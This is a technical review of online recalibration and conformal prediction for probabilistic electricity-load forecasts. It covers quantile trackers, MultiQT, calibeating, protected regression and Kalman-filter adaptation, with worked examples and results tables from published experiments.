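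*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several trackers with different settings. Each tracker receives a loss for the width of its interval and a penalty if the interval missed the outcome. Trackers with lower losses get more weight, but a small share of the weight always goes back to the others so that early bad luck can't eliminate one. The penalty for misses rises when the combined interval covers too little and falls when it covers too much. This adjustment matters because each tracker updates on its own hits and misses, so the summing argument applies to each tracker's interval but not to the average that the operator receives.

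Angelopoulos and colleagues add two more components to the tracker, modeled on the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers that regulate industrial machinery. An integrator adds a correction that grows steeply as the running total of coverage errors becomes large. A "scorecaster", a second forecasting model, predicts the next error from past ones. If load exceeds its forecast every evening, the scorecaster can raise the quantile before the evening starts, while a plain tracker has to miss first. Long-run coverage holds whatever the scorecaster predicts, because the integrator corrects for its mistakes. But a scorecaster trained on errors with no pattern adds noise, and in some of the stock price tests it made the intervals less stable.

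### Outcomes that arrive late

Both update rules assume that the outcome arrives before the next forecast. Day-ahead load forecasts violate this assumption because the operator issues 24 quantiles before learning any of the outcomes. Gibbs and Candès left this problem open.

The simplest solution is to apply each update when its outcome arrives. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) does this for weather forecasts from 2022 to 2024, and proves that the coverage error after T forecasts with a delay of d steps is at most

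(b + dη) / (ηT)

where b is the range of possible outcomes. With no extra delay, d is 1. A delay of 24 hours therefore raises the limit by 23/8,760, or 0.26 points, over a year. The guarantee hardly suffers, but the forecasts can. If a heatwave causes load to exceed all 24 of a day's quantiles, a 20 MW tracker learns of 24 misses and raises the quantile by 456 MW, perhaps just as the heatwave ends. A tracker with immediate outcomes would have started rising after the first miss and might have avoided some of the others.

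A separate tracker for each hour of the day limits this overreaction. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) does this for wind and solar forecasts issued at noon for the following day. By noon, the operator knows that day's output at 2, 6 and 10 am, so those trackers have no extra delay. The trackers for 2, 6 and 10 pm have to use the previous day's output. Each tracker gets only one outcome a day, so a 20 MW step would take most of a year to recover half of an 800 MW shift, compared with 12 days with hourly updates. A 200 MW step would take about a month, but the wobble would be about 240 MW.

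Separate trackers can also correct errors that differ between horizons, which a single level map can't. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) aims mainly for long-run coverage at every horizon and narrow intervals, and lets users ask for intervals that change smoothly from one horizon to the next.

Errors at neighbouring horizons are related, so treating the horizons separately discards some information. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reviews methods that use this information. Wang and Hyndman's AcMCP predicts part of each multi-step error from earlier errors and includes the prediction in the quantile update. Bellman conformal inference uses the forecast intervals for several steps ahead to choose the level to request now, balancing coverage against width.

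### Coverage, width and recovery in experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the quantile tracker with adaptive conformal inference on Amazon's daily share price from 2006 to 2014, using 90% intervals and four base forecasters. They capped the adaptive method's intervals at the largest error seen so far, because otherwise some were infinite. The longest run of misses is a rough guide to how quickly each method recovered.

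| Base forecaster | Coverage: adaptive, tracker | Average width: adaptive, tracker | Longest run of misses: adaptive, tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 89.8%, 89.8% | 44.9, 28.4 | 2, 2 |
| Theta | 89.8%, 89.6% | 43.3, 27.8 | 2, 2 |
| Prophet | 88.4%, 89.7% | 52.6, 42.6 | 8, 3 |
| Transformer | 88.4%, 89.7% | 60.5, 54.2 | 7, 3 |

The tracker gave similar or better coverage with intervals 10 to 37% narrower. Larger steps narrowed the intervals for the autoregressive and Theta models, whose forecasts were already good. But for the Transformer, they increased the tracker's average interval width from 54 to 70 and its longest run of misses from 3 to 9. The adaptive method's longest run rose from 7 to 21. A larger step doesn't always speed recovery, because it also lowers the quantile further after several covered outcomes.

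The same paper tested the methods on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every method's coverage rounded to 90%. With the Transformer forecaster, adaptive conformal inference had a median interval width of 0.43, and at least a tenth of its intervals were infinite. The full PID method had a median width of 0.18 and no infinite intervals. Most of the improvement probably comes from the scorecaster, which learned the daily pattern in the forecaster's errors, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of moving the quantile instead of the level. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that gains this large should be expected only with an imperfect forecaster. The test used only the first 2,000 half-hours, about six weeks.

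In forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, the PID method improved coverage during the winter wave of 2020–21. The official ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times in ten weeks, while the corrected ones missed three times. Over the full two years, coverage rose from 82% to 86%, further above the 80% target, and the average interval became 37% wider. The scorecaster could help in the winter wave because it used errors from all 50 states, which had the wave at about the same time.

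Restoring coverage often requires wider intervals. In the Delhi experiment described earlier, the adaptive intervals that restored late-year coverage were 46% wider on average than the frozen ones. Vashishtha calls such widening unavoidable when the errors grow.

### Why separate trackers cross

An operator who needs several quantiles might run a separate tracker for each. Each tracker would then have the right long-run coverage, but the quantiles could get out of order. If the outcome falls between the 90% and 95% quantiles, a step of 20 MW raises the lower one by 18 MW and lowers the upper one by 1 MW, so the gap narrows by 19 MW. Quantiles that are 1.5 GW apart can go through many such updates and stay in order, but with closely spaced levels and larger steps, a few updates can be enough to reverse them. Ding and colleagues ran separate trackers at 23 levels on weekly forecasts of Covid-19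 deaths, and found at least one pair of quantiles out of order in 87% of weeks on average.

Ding and colleagues show that sorting the quantiles before issuing them can destroy the coverage guarantee, and so can isotonic regression, the usual way to repair crossed forecasts. Their example has levels of 50% and 75% and repeats a cycle of eight outcomes forever. The table shows the offsets in force when each outcome arrives, using a step of 100 MW.

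| Outcome | Offset, 50% level (MW) | Offset, 75% level (MW) | Where the outcome falls | Covered at 50%? | Covered at 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Above both | No | No |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | Between | No | Yes |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | Between | Yes | No |
| 4 | 50 | 125 | Below both | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | Below both | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | −50 | 75 | Below both | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | −100 | 50 | Between | No | Yes |
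| 8 | −50 | 25 | Between | No | Yes |

After the eighth outcome, both offsets are back at zero. The 50% tracker has covered four of the eight outcomes and the 75% tracker six, which matches their target rates. But the quantiles crossed at the third outcome, when the 50% quantile was 50 MW above the 75% quantile.

Sorting swaps the two values at that point. The 50% quantile then misses the third outcome and the 75% quantile covers it, so their coverage becomes 37.5% (3/8) and 87.5% (7/8). Isotonic regression instead sets both quantiles to the average, 75 MW. If the outcome is 60 MW, both cover it and the 75% quantile's coverage rises to 87.5%. If the outcome is 90 MW, both miss it and the 50% quantile's coverage falls to 37.5%. These errors persist because the cycle repeats.

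The repair fails because the trackers keep updating on quantiles that were never issued. The 50% tracker records a hit at the third outcome even though the issued quantile missed, so it does not correct for the miss.

### The multi-level quantile tracker

Ding and colleagues' method, MultiQT, keeps a hidden offset for each level, which the user never sees. It works in three steps:

1. Add the hidden offsets to the base quantiles and run isotonic regression across the levels, so that the results are in order.
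2. Issue these ordered quantiles.
3. When the outcome arrives, check whether each issued quantile covered it, and use the result to update the hidden offset at that level by the tracker's rule.

At the third outcome in the example, the hidden offsets are 100 and 50 MW, and MultiQT issues 75 MW for both. If the outcome is 60 MW, both issued quantiles cover it, and the hidden offsets fall from 100 to 50 MW and from 50 to 25 MW. They are still crossed, but the gap has halved, and another hit or miss would close it. Pooled quantiles are equal, so they always hit or miss together, and each update moves their hidden offsets towards the right order by the step size times the difference between their levels.

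The summing argument now applies to the quantiles the operator receives. At each level, the average coverage error equals the net movement of the hidden offset divided by ηT, so the operator can calculate it directly from the offsets.

Small changes to the method break it. It can fail if the next update starts from the issued values instead of the hidden ones. Suppose the 20% and 30% quantiles start equal, the first outcome falls above both, and the second falls between them. Isotonic regression then returns both quantiles to their starting point. If this cycle repeats forever, the 20% quantile never covers an outcome and the 30% quantile covers half of them. If MultiQT sorts the quantiles instead of pooling them, outcomes that fall between the two can push the hidden offsets further apart in the wrong order without limit, so that one level eventually covers nothing and the other everything.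 Requiring a minimum gap between neighbouring quantiles causes the same failure.

The proof limits the total coverage error across m levels. If the errors never exceed R and the offsets start at zero,

√(sum of squared coverage errors) ≤ √(m/T + 2Rm²/(ηdT))

where d is the distance from the most extreme level to 0 or 1, so 0.05 if the levels run from 5% to 95%. The limit shrinks to zero as T grows, for any sequence of outcomes. It is too loose to help an operator plan. With seven levels, errors of up to 2 GW and a step of 20 MW, it is still above 100 percentage points after a year, while the limit for a single tracker is 1.2 points. The single tracker's limit shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and this one only in proportion to 1/√T. Ding and colleagues prove the faster rate for MultiQT when the base forecast is a single number used at every level, and leave the general case open. Late outcomes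 loosen the limit a little further.

They also prove that with a suitable step, MultiQT's average pinball loss is eventually no worse than that of the uncorrected forecasts, or of the best fixed set of offsets chosen in hindsight. Its coverage and loss guarantees conflict, because large steps tighten the limit on coverage error and small ones tighten the limit on loss. Whether every method faces this trade-off is also an open question.

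In their experiments, Ding and colleagues set each step to a tenth of the 90th percentile of recent absolute errors, so that one extreme error would not inflate it. They first corrected 15 teams' forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in 50 US states, at 23 quantile levels and one to four weeks ahead. Calibration improved for every team at every horizon, and the calibration error usually fell close to zero. The pinball loss stayed about the same or improved slightly.

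They then corrected day-ahead forecasts for 2018 at 264 wind sites and 226 proposed solar sites in Texas, at 99 quantile levels. The raw wind forecasts were generally too high and the solar intervals too narrow. After the correction, the reliability curves were almost on the diagonal, and the pinball loss did not rise substantially at any site. It generally fell a lot for solar power, because the raw solar forecasts were poor.

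MultiQT adjusts quantiles towards their target coverage even when the raw forecasts are exactly right. At 2 am, solar output and every raw quantile are zero, so every quantile covers every outcome, yet MultiQT still achieved near-perfect calibration at that hour. To cover only 5% of such nights, a 5% quantile must be below zero on the other 95%, so the corrected forecasts must have included small negative amounts of solar power. Ding and colleagues note that nobody would need a forecast for those hours.

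Both experiments mainly compare the corrected forecasts with the uncorrected ones, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would have come from refitting a level map on recent weeks instead.

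## Guarantees for any sequence of outcomes, and when the forecaster must change too

Suppose a forecaster issues the whole real line as its interval nine times in a row, then an empty interval, and repeats this forever. The whole line always contains the outcome and the empty interval never does, so coverage is exactly 90% after every tenth forecast, whatever the load is. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* uses such a cycle as a baseline that has perfect coverage and no practical use. An operator could not use these intervals to decide how much reserve to buy. The quantile tracker's guarantee also holds for any sequence of outcomes and covers only the long-run average.

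### What long-run coverage leaves out

Correct average coverage over the long run doesn't ensure correct coverage in any particular stretch of time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a forecaster that issues the widest possible interval for the first 90% of the period and the narrowest, which is empty, for the rest. Over a calendar year, its coverage would be perfect until late November and zero for the last five weeks. Spreading out the empty intervals shortens the bad stretches, but each interval is still certain either to cover the outcome or to miss it. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) states more generally that correct long-run coverage neither ensures coverage at any one time nor rules out vacuous intervals.

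Coverage can also fail in particular conditions. If the empty intervals all fall on the coldest tenth of days, pooled coverage is 90% but coverage on those days is zero. Even forecasts with the right coverage in every condition can be useless. A forecaster who randomly issues the whole line 90% of the time and the empty interval 10% of the time has 90% coverage at every hour and temperature. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that when inputs vary continuously, as temperature does, any method that guarantees coverage at every input value for every possible distribution must issue intervals of infinite average length. This holds even if the actual distribution is simple.

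These forecasters lack sharpness, which shows up in a score such as the pinball loss. Suppose the widest interval extends 10 GW either side of a point forecast, and every outcome is 5 GW away from it. A fixed interval of ±5 GW has zero pinball loss. The trivial forecaster's loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 GW on nine forecasts out of ten and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 GW on the tenth, an average of 0.9 GW that never shrinks. A forecaster's regret is its loss minus the loss of a benchmark on the same outcomes. Regret vanishes if its average per forecast falls to zero or below as forecasts accumulate.

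A very tight limit on long-run coverage error can make forecasts worse. A 95% quantile that is exactly right misses 438 hours in an average year, with a standard deviation of 20 hours from chance alone. To keep the count closer to 438 than that, a method has to move its quantile away from the correct value. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* proves how tight the limit can be before forecasts must get worse. Suppose the coverage error after T forecasts must stay below a limit proportional to T^(−β). If β is at most 1/2, a method can do as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction, apart from a constant factor. If β is larger, the errors in coverage at each moment must add up to a total that grows at least as fast as T^β. A tracker with a fixed step has β = 1, so its quantile never stops fluctuating, and no other method with so tight a guarantee can avoid this.

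### Calibration and regret together

Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, set two requirements for correcting a whole distribution online. Both should hold for any sequence of outcomes, including one an adversary chooses to make the forecasts do badly.

- The corrected forecasts are calibrated to within ε. If ε is 0.01, then among the times when the forecast gave load a 90% probability of staying below 100 GW, it did so 89% to 91% of the time in the long run.
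- The average CRPS is eventually at most ε worse than that of the base forecaster.

Calibration and low regret relative to the base forecasts are each easy to achieve alone. Leaving the base forecasts unchanged gives zero regret but does nothing to calibrate them, while always forecasting the long-run frequency gives calibration but loses the base forecaster's skill. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* shows this loss on historical rain data, where the forecasts of a calibration algorithm that ignores the weather settled at the average frequency of rain.

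The regret has to use a proper score, meaning one whose average is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. Suppose it rains on 70% of days and the loss is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). Always stating 100% gives an average loss of 0.30, while always stating the calibrated 70% gives 0.42. Under this loss, a calibrated forecaster's regret against a base forecaster that always states 100% would keep growing.

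Their algorithm corrects probabilities instead of quantiles:

1. Divide the probabilities from 0 to 1 into M bands of equal width, and give each band its own calibration routine for yes-or-no events.
2. When the base forecaster issues F, find the band that contains F(z) for each load z. The current output of that band's routine is the corrected probability G(z).
3. When the outcome y arrives, tell every routine whether the PIT value F(y) was at or below the upper edge of its band.

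With 20 bands, a base forecast that gives a 93% probability of load staying below 99 GW falls in the band from 0.90 to 0.95. If only 90% of recent PIT values were at or below 0.95, the routine for that band will output about 0.90, which becomes the corrected probability. Together, the routines produce a level map with one value per band, updated after every outcome. Because they run separately, their outputs may not rise from band to band, and the corrected distribution then needs a repair like the one for crossed quantiles.

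### Why the forecasts have to be random

Each routine picks its forecasts from a grid of probabilities such as 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and the forecasts must be right within each group that shares a stated probability. No deterministic method can guarantee this. An adversary who sees the forecast can make the event happen whenever the stated probability is 50% or less, and prevent it otherwise, so every stated probability is wrong by about 50 points or more. The known algorithms draw the forecast at random between neighbouring grid values, so the adversary can't tell in advance which value it will be. The quantile tracker needs no random draws because it guarantees only pooled coverage.

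Weather doesn't react to forecasts, so an operator might reasonably use the routine's average output instead of a random draw. Deshpande and colleagues included this version in their experiments.

Guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes take a long time to become useful. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) settled the best possible rate for yes-or-no outcomes. To keep the calibration error within ε and the squared loss within ε² of the base forecaster's, a method needs a number of forecasts proportional to 1/ε³, and no method can do better on every sequence. Earlier methods needed 1/ε⁸ and then 1/ε⁴. Ignoring constant factors, an error of five percentage points requires 8,000 hourly forecasts, or 11 months, and an error of one point requires a million, or 114 years.

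### A gap in the proof for distributions

In the yes-or-no version of this construction, each routine learns only from forecasts in its own band, but in the version for distributions, step 3 trains every routine on every forecast. The proof still applies each routine's guarantee separately to the forecasts whose probability at a given load fell in that routine's band, and those forecasts can differ from the rest.

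Suppose the forecast median is 90 GW on half of all days, and load always falls below it. On the other half, the median is 110 GW, and load always exceeds it. Load is then below the median on half of all days, so the routine for the median can output 50% forever and be perfectly calibrated. But the corrected forecast gives a 50% probability of load below 90 GW on days when load is always below 90 GW. The algorithm therefore ensures pooled calibration, as a level map does on stable data, but not calibration at each load separately.

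The regret guarantee has the same weakness. CRPS is in gigawatts, so errors on days with wide forecasts count for more. Suppose that on a random half of days the forecaster states a spread of 4 GW and the errors match it, while on the other days it states 1 GW and the errors have a spread of 2 GW. The routines converge on a correction halfway between what the two kinds of day need. This improves the narrow forecasts but worsens the wide ones by more, so the average CRPS stays about 0.7% worse than the base forecaster's however long the run. The loss disappears if every forecast has the same spread.

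### Experiments with the online method

Deshpande and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets, feeding in the data in small batches. After each batch they refitted the base model, a Bayesian linear regression, and updated the correction. The error in the table is the sum of squared differences between the share of PIT values in each slot and the share that should fall there. The second column gives results for an ordinary recalibration map, estimated from a running average of past outcomes.

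| Dataset | No correction | Ordinary map | Online, average output | Online, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to water fleas | 0.0081 | 0.0055 | 0.0058 | 0.0027 |
| Toxicity to minnows | 0.0111 | 0.0097 | 0.0084 | 0.0031 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.3322 | 0.2857 | 0.1702 | 0.1156 |
| Comments on Facebook posts | 0.2510 | 0.0589 | 0.0623 | 0.0518 |

The random version had the lowest error on all four datasets. Its error was 51 to 68% lower than the ordinary map's on the first three and 12% lower on the Facebook data, the largest dataset, with 10,000 cases. Three of the datasets describe molecules or buildings and have no natural time order, so they are a weak test of drift. The scores measure only calibration, so they don't show whether the corrected forecasts stayed sharp.

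A second experiment used the corrected forecasts to make decisions. Bayesian optimisation uses a model of an unknown function to choose where to look next for its minimum, so the distribution of the data depends on earlier choices. Recalibration lowered the average minimum found over five runs on all four benchmarks in the results table. The gain was clear only on the six-hump camel function, where the average fell from −0.38 to −1.03. On the other three, the improvement was less than two standard errors.

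### Calibeating: removing the calibration error and nothing else

Scores for yes-or-no forecasts can be split into two parts, which shows what recalibration can achieve. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and the refinement score measures how well the forecaster sorts cases into groups with different frequencies.

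Suppose that on half of the days a forecaster gives a 70% chance that load will exceed 100 GW, and on the other half a 20% chance. Load exceeds 100 GW on 85% of the first group of days and 15% of the second. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.140, of which 0.0125 is calibration error and 0.1275 is refinement. Someone who always says 50%, the overall frequency, is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that the calibration score is no test of expertise, since anyone can make it arbitrarily small. They propose that a correction should instead "calibeat" the forecaster, which means reaching a Brier score no worse than the forecaster's refinement score, here 0.1275.

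Their simplest method does this with one average per group. When the forecaster says 70%, the corrected forecast is the fraction of past days with a 70% forecast on which the event happened. The method is deterministic and needs no assumptions about the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the corrected forecasts are calibrated.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are calibrated under every bounded proper score. Calibeating another forecast under the Brier score, however, doesn't guarantee calibeating it under other proper scores, and the paper constructs a counterexample. The guarantee does carry over if the method groups cases by both the old forecast and the new one. The paper also shows that calibration error, measured by the score that a decision implies, is exactly the regret from acting on the forecasts at face value.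 For an operator who buys reserve by a stated probability, zero calibration error therefore means that no fixed relabelling of the probabilities would have led to better purchases.

### Online Platt scaling with calibeating

*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* first improves the base forecaster by updating the two parameters of Platt scaling after every outcome, using an online form of logistic regression. Its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best fixed pair of parameters by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of T. The best fixed pair may be badly calibrated, so a second stage, calibeating, sorts the updated forecasts into ten groups. The tracking version of this stage issues the average past outcome in the group, while the hedging version draws the forecast at random. Only the hedging version has a calibration guarantee for any sequence.

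With ten groups, hedging's expected calibration error is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 + 20/√T after T forecasts. For hourly forecasts, this limit is 26 percentage points after a year and 12 after ten years. Tracking has no such guarantee, but it had the lowest error in most of the experiments.

In one simulation, the inputs drifted over 6,000 cases while a base model trained on the first 1,000 stayed fixed. The table shows the calibration error and the accuracy of the yes-or-no predictions, before any calibeating.

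| Cases | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, updated | Error, frozen | Error, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,501–2,000 | 81% | 82% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3,501–4,000 | 43% | 62% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 5,501–6,000 | 24% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.13 |

By the end, the frozen model predicted the opposite of what happened, and the updated correction reversed its predictions. A level map couldn't do this because it never decreases. In the middle period, the frozen model was right for some inputs and wrong for others, which no two-parameter curve could fix. The correction moved the probabilities towards the middle and left four in ten cases misclassified.

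The study reordered four real datasets to create drift. On these, Platt scaling refitted on all past data every few hundred cases did almost as well as updating after every case, but periodic refitting did much worse in some synthetic tests. Calibeating usually reduced the error further, with negligible loss of sharpness. All these results concern yes-or-no events. The method could correct the probability that load exceeds 100 GW, but correcting the full distribution would need a separate copy of the method for every threshold.

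### Protected regression: betting against the current forecast

In *Protected probabilistic regression*, Vovk (2021) turns the kind of sequential betting test described earlier into a correction. The bets are on PIT values, and the forecaster uses the winning bets to revise the next forecast.

The bettor's wealth starts at 1, split equally between three accounts. One account bets that PIT values will be high, another that they will be low, and the third doesn't bet. After a PIT value u, the first account grows by a factor of 1 + (u − 0.5), the second by 1 − (u − 0.5), and the third stays the same. Before each forecast, the accounts put 1% of their money into a pool and share it equally, so that a losing account can recover after a change. The corrected forecast gives a load y the probability B(F(y)), where

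B(v) = v − (s/2) · v(1 − v)

and s is the difference between the "high" and "low" accounts as a share of total wealth. If load has recently exceeded its forecasts, the "high" account holds most of the money and s is close to 1. The old median then gets a probability of 37.5%, and the old 95% quantile becomes the 92.6% quantile. B is a level map with one parameter.

The wealth always equals the density that the corrected forecasts gave to the outcomes, divided by the density that the base forecasts gave them, so any gain in wealth is a gain in log score. Averaging four versions of the bettor, one of which never bets, keeps the wealth above 1/4. The corrected forecasts' total log loss can therefore never exceed the base forecaster's by more than ln 4 = 1.39, however many forecasts there are. Vovk calls this largest possible loss the price of protection. This is a very strong regret guarantee,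 but it doesn't ensure calibration. Bets of this form also earn nothing from a forecaster that is equally overconfident at both ends, because its PIT values are too high as often as they are too low. Correcting that overconfidence would need a bet on extreme PIT values.

Vovk simulated 1,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0, then 1,000 with mean 1, while the base forecaster assumed a mean of 0 throughout. The single bettor's wealth fell to 0.011 before the change and rose to about 10⁹¹ by the end. A forecaster who knew the truth would have gained a factor of about 10²¹⁷. On a log scale, the bets captured less than half of the possible gain because s can't exceed 1, which lets the corrected median move by at most 0.3 standard deviations when the true median had moved by 1. Allowing s to reach 2 raised this limit to 0.55. On 500 house price forecasts for Boston, the correction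 lowered the CRPS from 2.60 to 2.44. *Protected Probabilistic Classification Library* (Petej, 2025) presents a Python package that applies the same approach to classifiers.

### When recalibration is the wrong repair

All these methods relabel the base forecaster's probabilities. If the forecaster starts making errors that depend on the weather or the hour, applying the same correction to every forecast can restore coverage only by widening the intervals.

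Suppose a load forecaster's errors have a spread of 1.25 GW and it reports that spread correctly, so its 90% interval is the median ±2.06 GW. Then heat pumps raise load by 1.5 GW on cold days, and rooftop solar lowers it by 1.5 GW on mild days. Cold and mild days are equally common, and the forecaster has learned neither change.

| Forecast | 90% interval | Coverage | Average CRPS (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
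| Unchanged | ±2.06 GW | 67% | 1.18 |
| Recalibrated with one level map | ±3.10 GW | 90% | 1.12 |
| Updated to include both changes | ±2.06 GW | 90% | 0.71 |

Recalibration completely restores coverage but removes only 14% of the avoidable loss in CRPS. The operator buys 50% more upward reserve than it would need with an updated forecaster. Even so, load exceeds the top of the interval on 10% of cold-day hours instead of 5%, and almost never on mild days.

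If the forecast's bias and stated spread are both the same in every hour, a level map can shift the whole forecast by the right amount, and updating the forecaster adds nothing.

### Adapting the mean, the quantiles or both

*Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* compares these repairs on real data. Its central forecast is a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth effect for each input, such as temperature, time of day and day of the week. A set of quantile regressions then predicts the distribution of the errors around that forecast. The study compared frozen and adaptive versions of each layer:

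- A Kalman filter keeps the shapes of the effects and updates their weights as outcomes arrive.
- Gradient descent on the pinball loss updates the coefficients of the quantile regressions. The study runs it with several step sizes at once and combines the results.

The British data cover half-hourly net load in 14 regions, with outcomes available after a one-day delay. The American data cover daily load in seven large cities, with no delay. The score is approximately the CRPS, scaled so that always forecasting the average load would score 1.

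| Central forecast | Quantiles | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US 2020 | US 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
| Adaptive | Frozen | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Adaptive | Normal distribution from the filter | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| Frozen | Adaptive | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
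| Adaptive | Adaptive | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The frozen system's score in Britain almost doubled in two years. Adapting either layer prevented nearly all of that increase, and adapting both gave the lowest score in every column. Even in 2019, a stable year, adaptation lowered the score by 13%.

Adapting the quantiles alone did surprisingly well. This is consistent with the example of heat pumps and solar panels because these quantile regressions use inputs. In Britain they include the time of day, the temperature and the wind speed, and in the US they include every effect in the central model. Updating their coefficients can move the forecast up on cold days and down on mild ones, which a level map or a single tracked offset can't do. The results support letting a correction depend on the inputs, but don't show that a pooled correction would have been enough.

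In the American cities, the frozen quantile regressions scored 0.391 in 2021 when applied to the adaptive central forecast. This was about three times worse than the 0.123 scored by the normal distribution that the filter produces around the same forecast without any correction. The study suggests that the pandemic changed daily life more in big cities, which may explain why this happened there and not in the British regions.

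The step size also mattered. With a frozen central forecast, the best single step size in the American cities was 0.01 in 2020 and 0.001 in 2021. A step of 0.1 scored 1.75 in 2021, much worse than the frozen system. Combining the step sizes beat the best single one in both years, and also in Britain.

The Kalman filter was more accurate than refitting the central model from scratch every day, even though it needs much less computing time once its settings are chosen. In Britain in 2021, the scaled root-mean-square error was 0.635 for the frozen model, 0.377 for the daily refit and 0.332 for the filter. The daily refit weights old and new data equally, so it has the same weakness as an expanding window.

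Adaptation can also make up for missing information. In the study, removing the installed solar and wind capacity from the inputs in 2019 raised the frozen system's score by more than 10%. The score of the system with an adaptive central forecast hardly changed, because the filter learned the growing effect of solar and wind from the outcomes.

### The French lockdown of 2020

An earlier test shows how these methods handle an abrupt change. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained an additive model of national load on data from 2012 to August 2019. They used observed temperatures, so the results don't include weather forecast errors. The table shows the average absolute error as a percentage of load.

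| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, constant weights assumed | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, drifting weights | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, drifting weights and a break on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Frozen model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
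| Weighted combination of 12 models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter that assumed constant weights did no better than the frozen model in the first month, because it gave every past outcome equal weight, so about eight years of normal data outweighed the new data. The filter with drifting weights adapted faster, and it did better still when Obst and colleagues specified that a break had occurred. The date of a slower change, such as the spread of heat pumps, is less obvious than that of the lockdown.

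No method that learns from French outcomes could have helped on the first day of the French lockdown. Obst and colleagues therefore adjusted the French model using data from Italy, whose lockdown began a week earlier. On the first two days, this cut the root-mean-square error from 3,005 to 1,984 MW, while the filter with the break had an error of 2,674 MW. Later the adjustment made the forecasts worse because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

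The combination also included a model that treated every day as a Saturday. It had an error of 6.09% by itself in the first month, but adding it reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Its forecasts were too low when the others were too high, so the errors partly cancelled.

The study produced only point forecasts, but its errors give a rough idea of how much wider the intervals would have been with recalibration alone. In the first month, the frozen model's root-mean-square error was 2.7 times its earlier level, so intervals centred on its forecasts would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to keep their coverage. With the best Kalman filter, the factor was about 1.8. Part of the frozen model's error was a steady overestimate, and a correction that can shift the intervals down would have removed that part without widening them.

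### Deciding what to update

An operator can estimate in advance how much recalibration could achieve. Foster and Hart show for the yes-or-no case that the refinement score is the lowest score any relabelling of the forecasts could reach. For load, the operator can similarly fit a level map on recent outcomes and score it on those same outcomes, which slightly overstates the gain. In the example with heat pumps and solar panels, a map fitted this way lowers the CRPS from 1.18 to 1.12 GW, but the score before the change was 0.71 GW. A single map therefore cannot remove most of the increase.

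The remaining loss doesn't prove that the forecaster is out of date, because load itself may have become harder to predict. Plotting the average error against temperature, hour and day of the week helps distinguish the two causes. If the average error varies with an input that is known in advance, a better forecaster could learn the pattern, and the central forecast needs updating. If the average error stays near zero everywhere but the spread of the errors has grown, recalibration can widen the forecast distribution to match. If the spread has grown only in some conditions, the correction has to depend on those conditions.

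Updating the forecaster doesn't remove the need for a correction. The filter's normal distributions in Britain were much closer to calibration than the frozen system's, but adapting the quantiles still improved them. An operator can refit the map after an update without waiting for new outcomes by rerunning the new forecaster on recent inputs, using only data available at the time, and fitting the map to the resulting errors.
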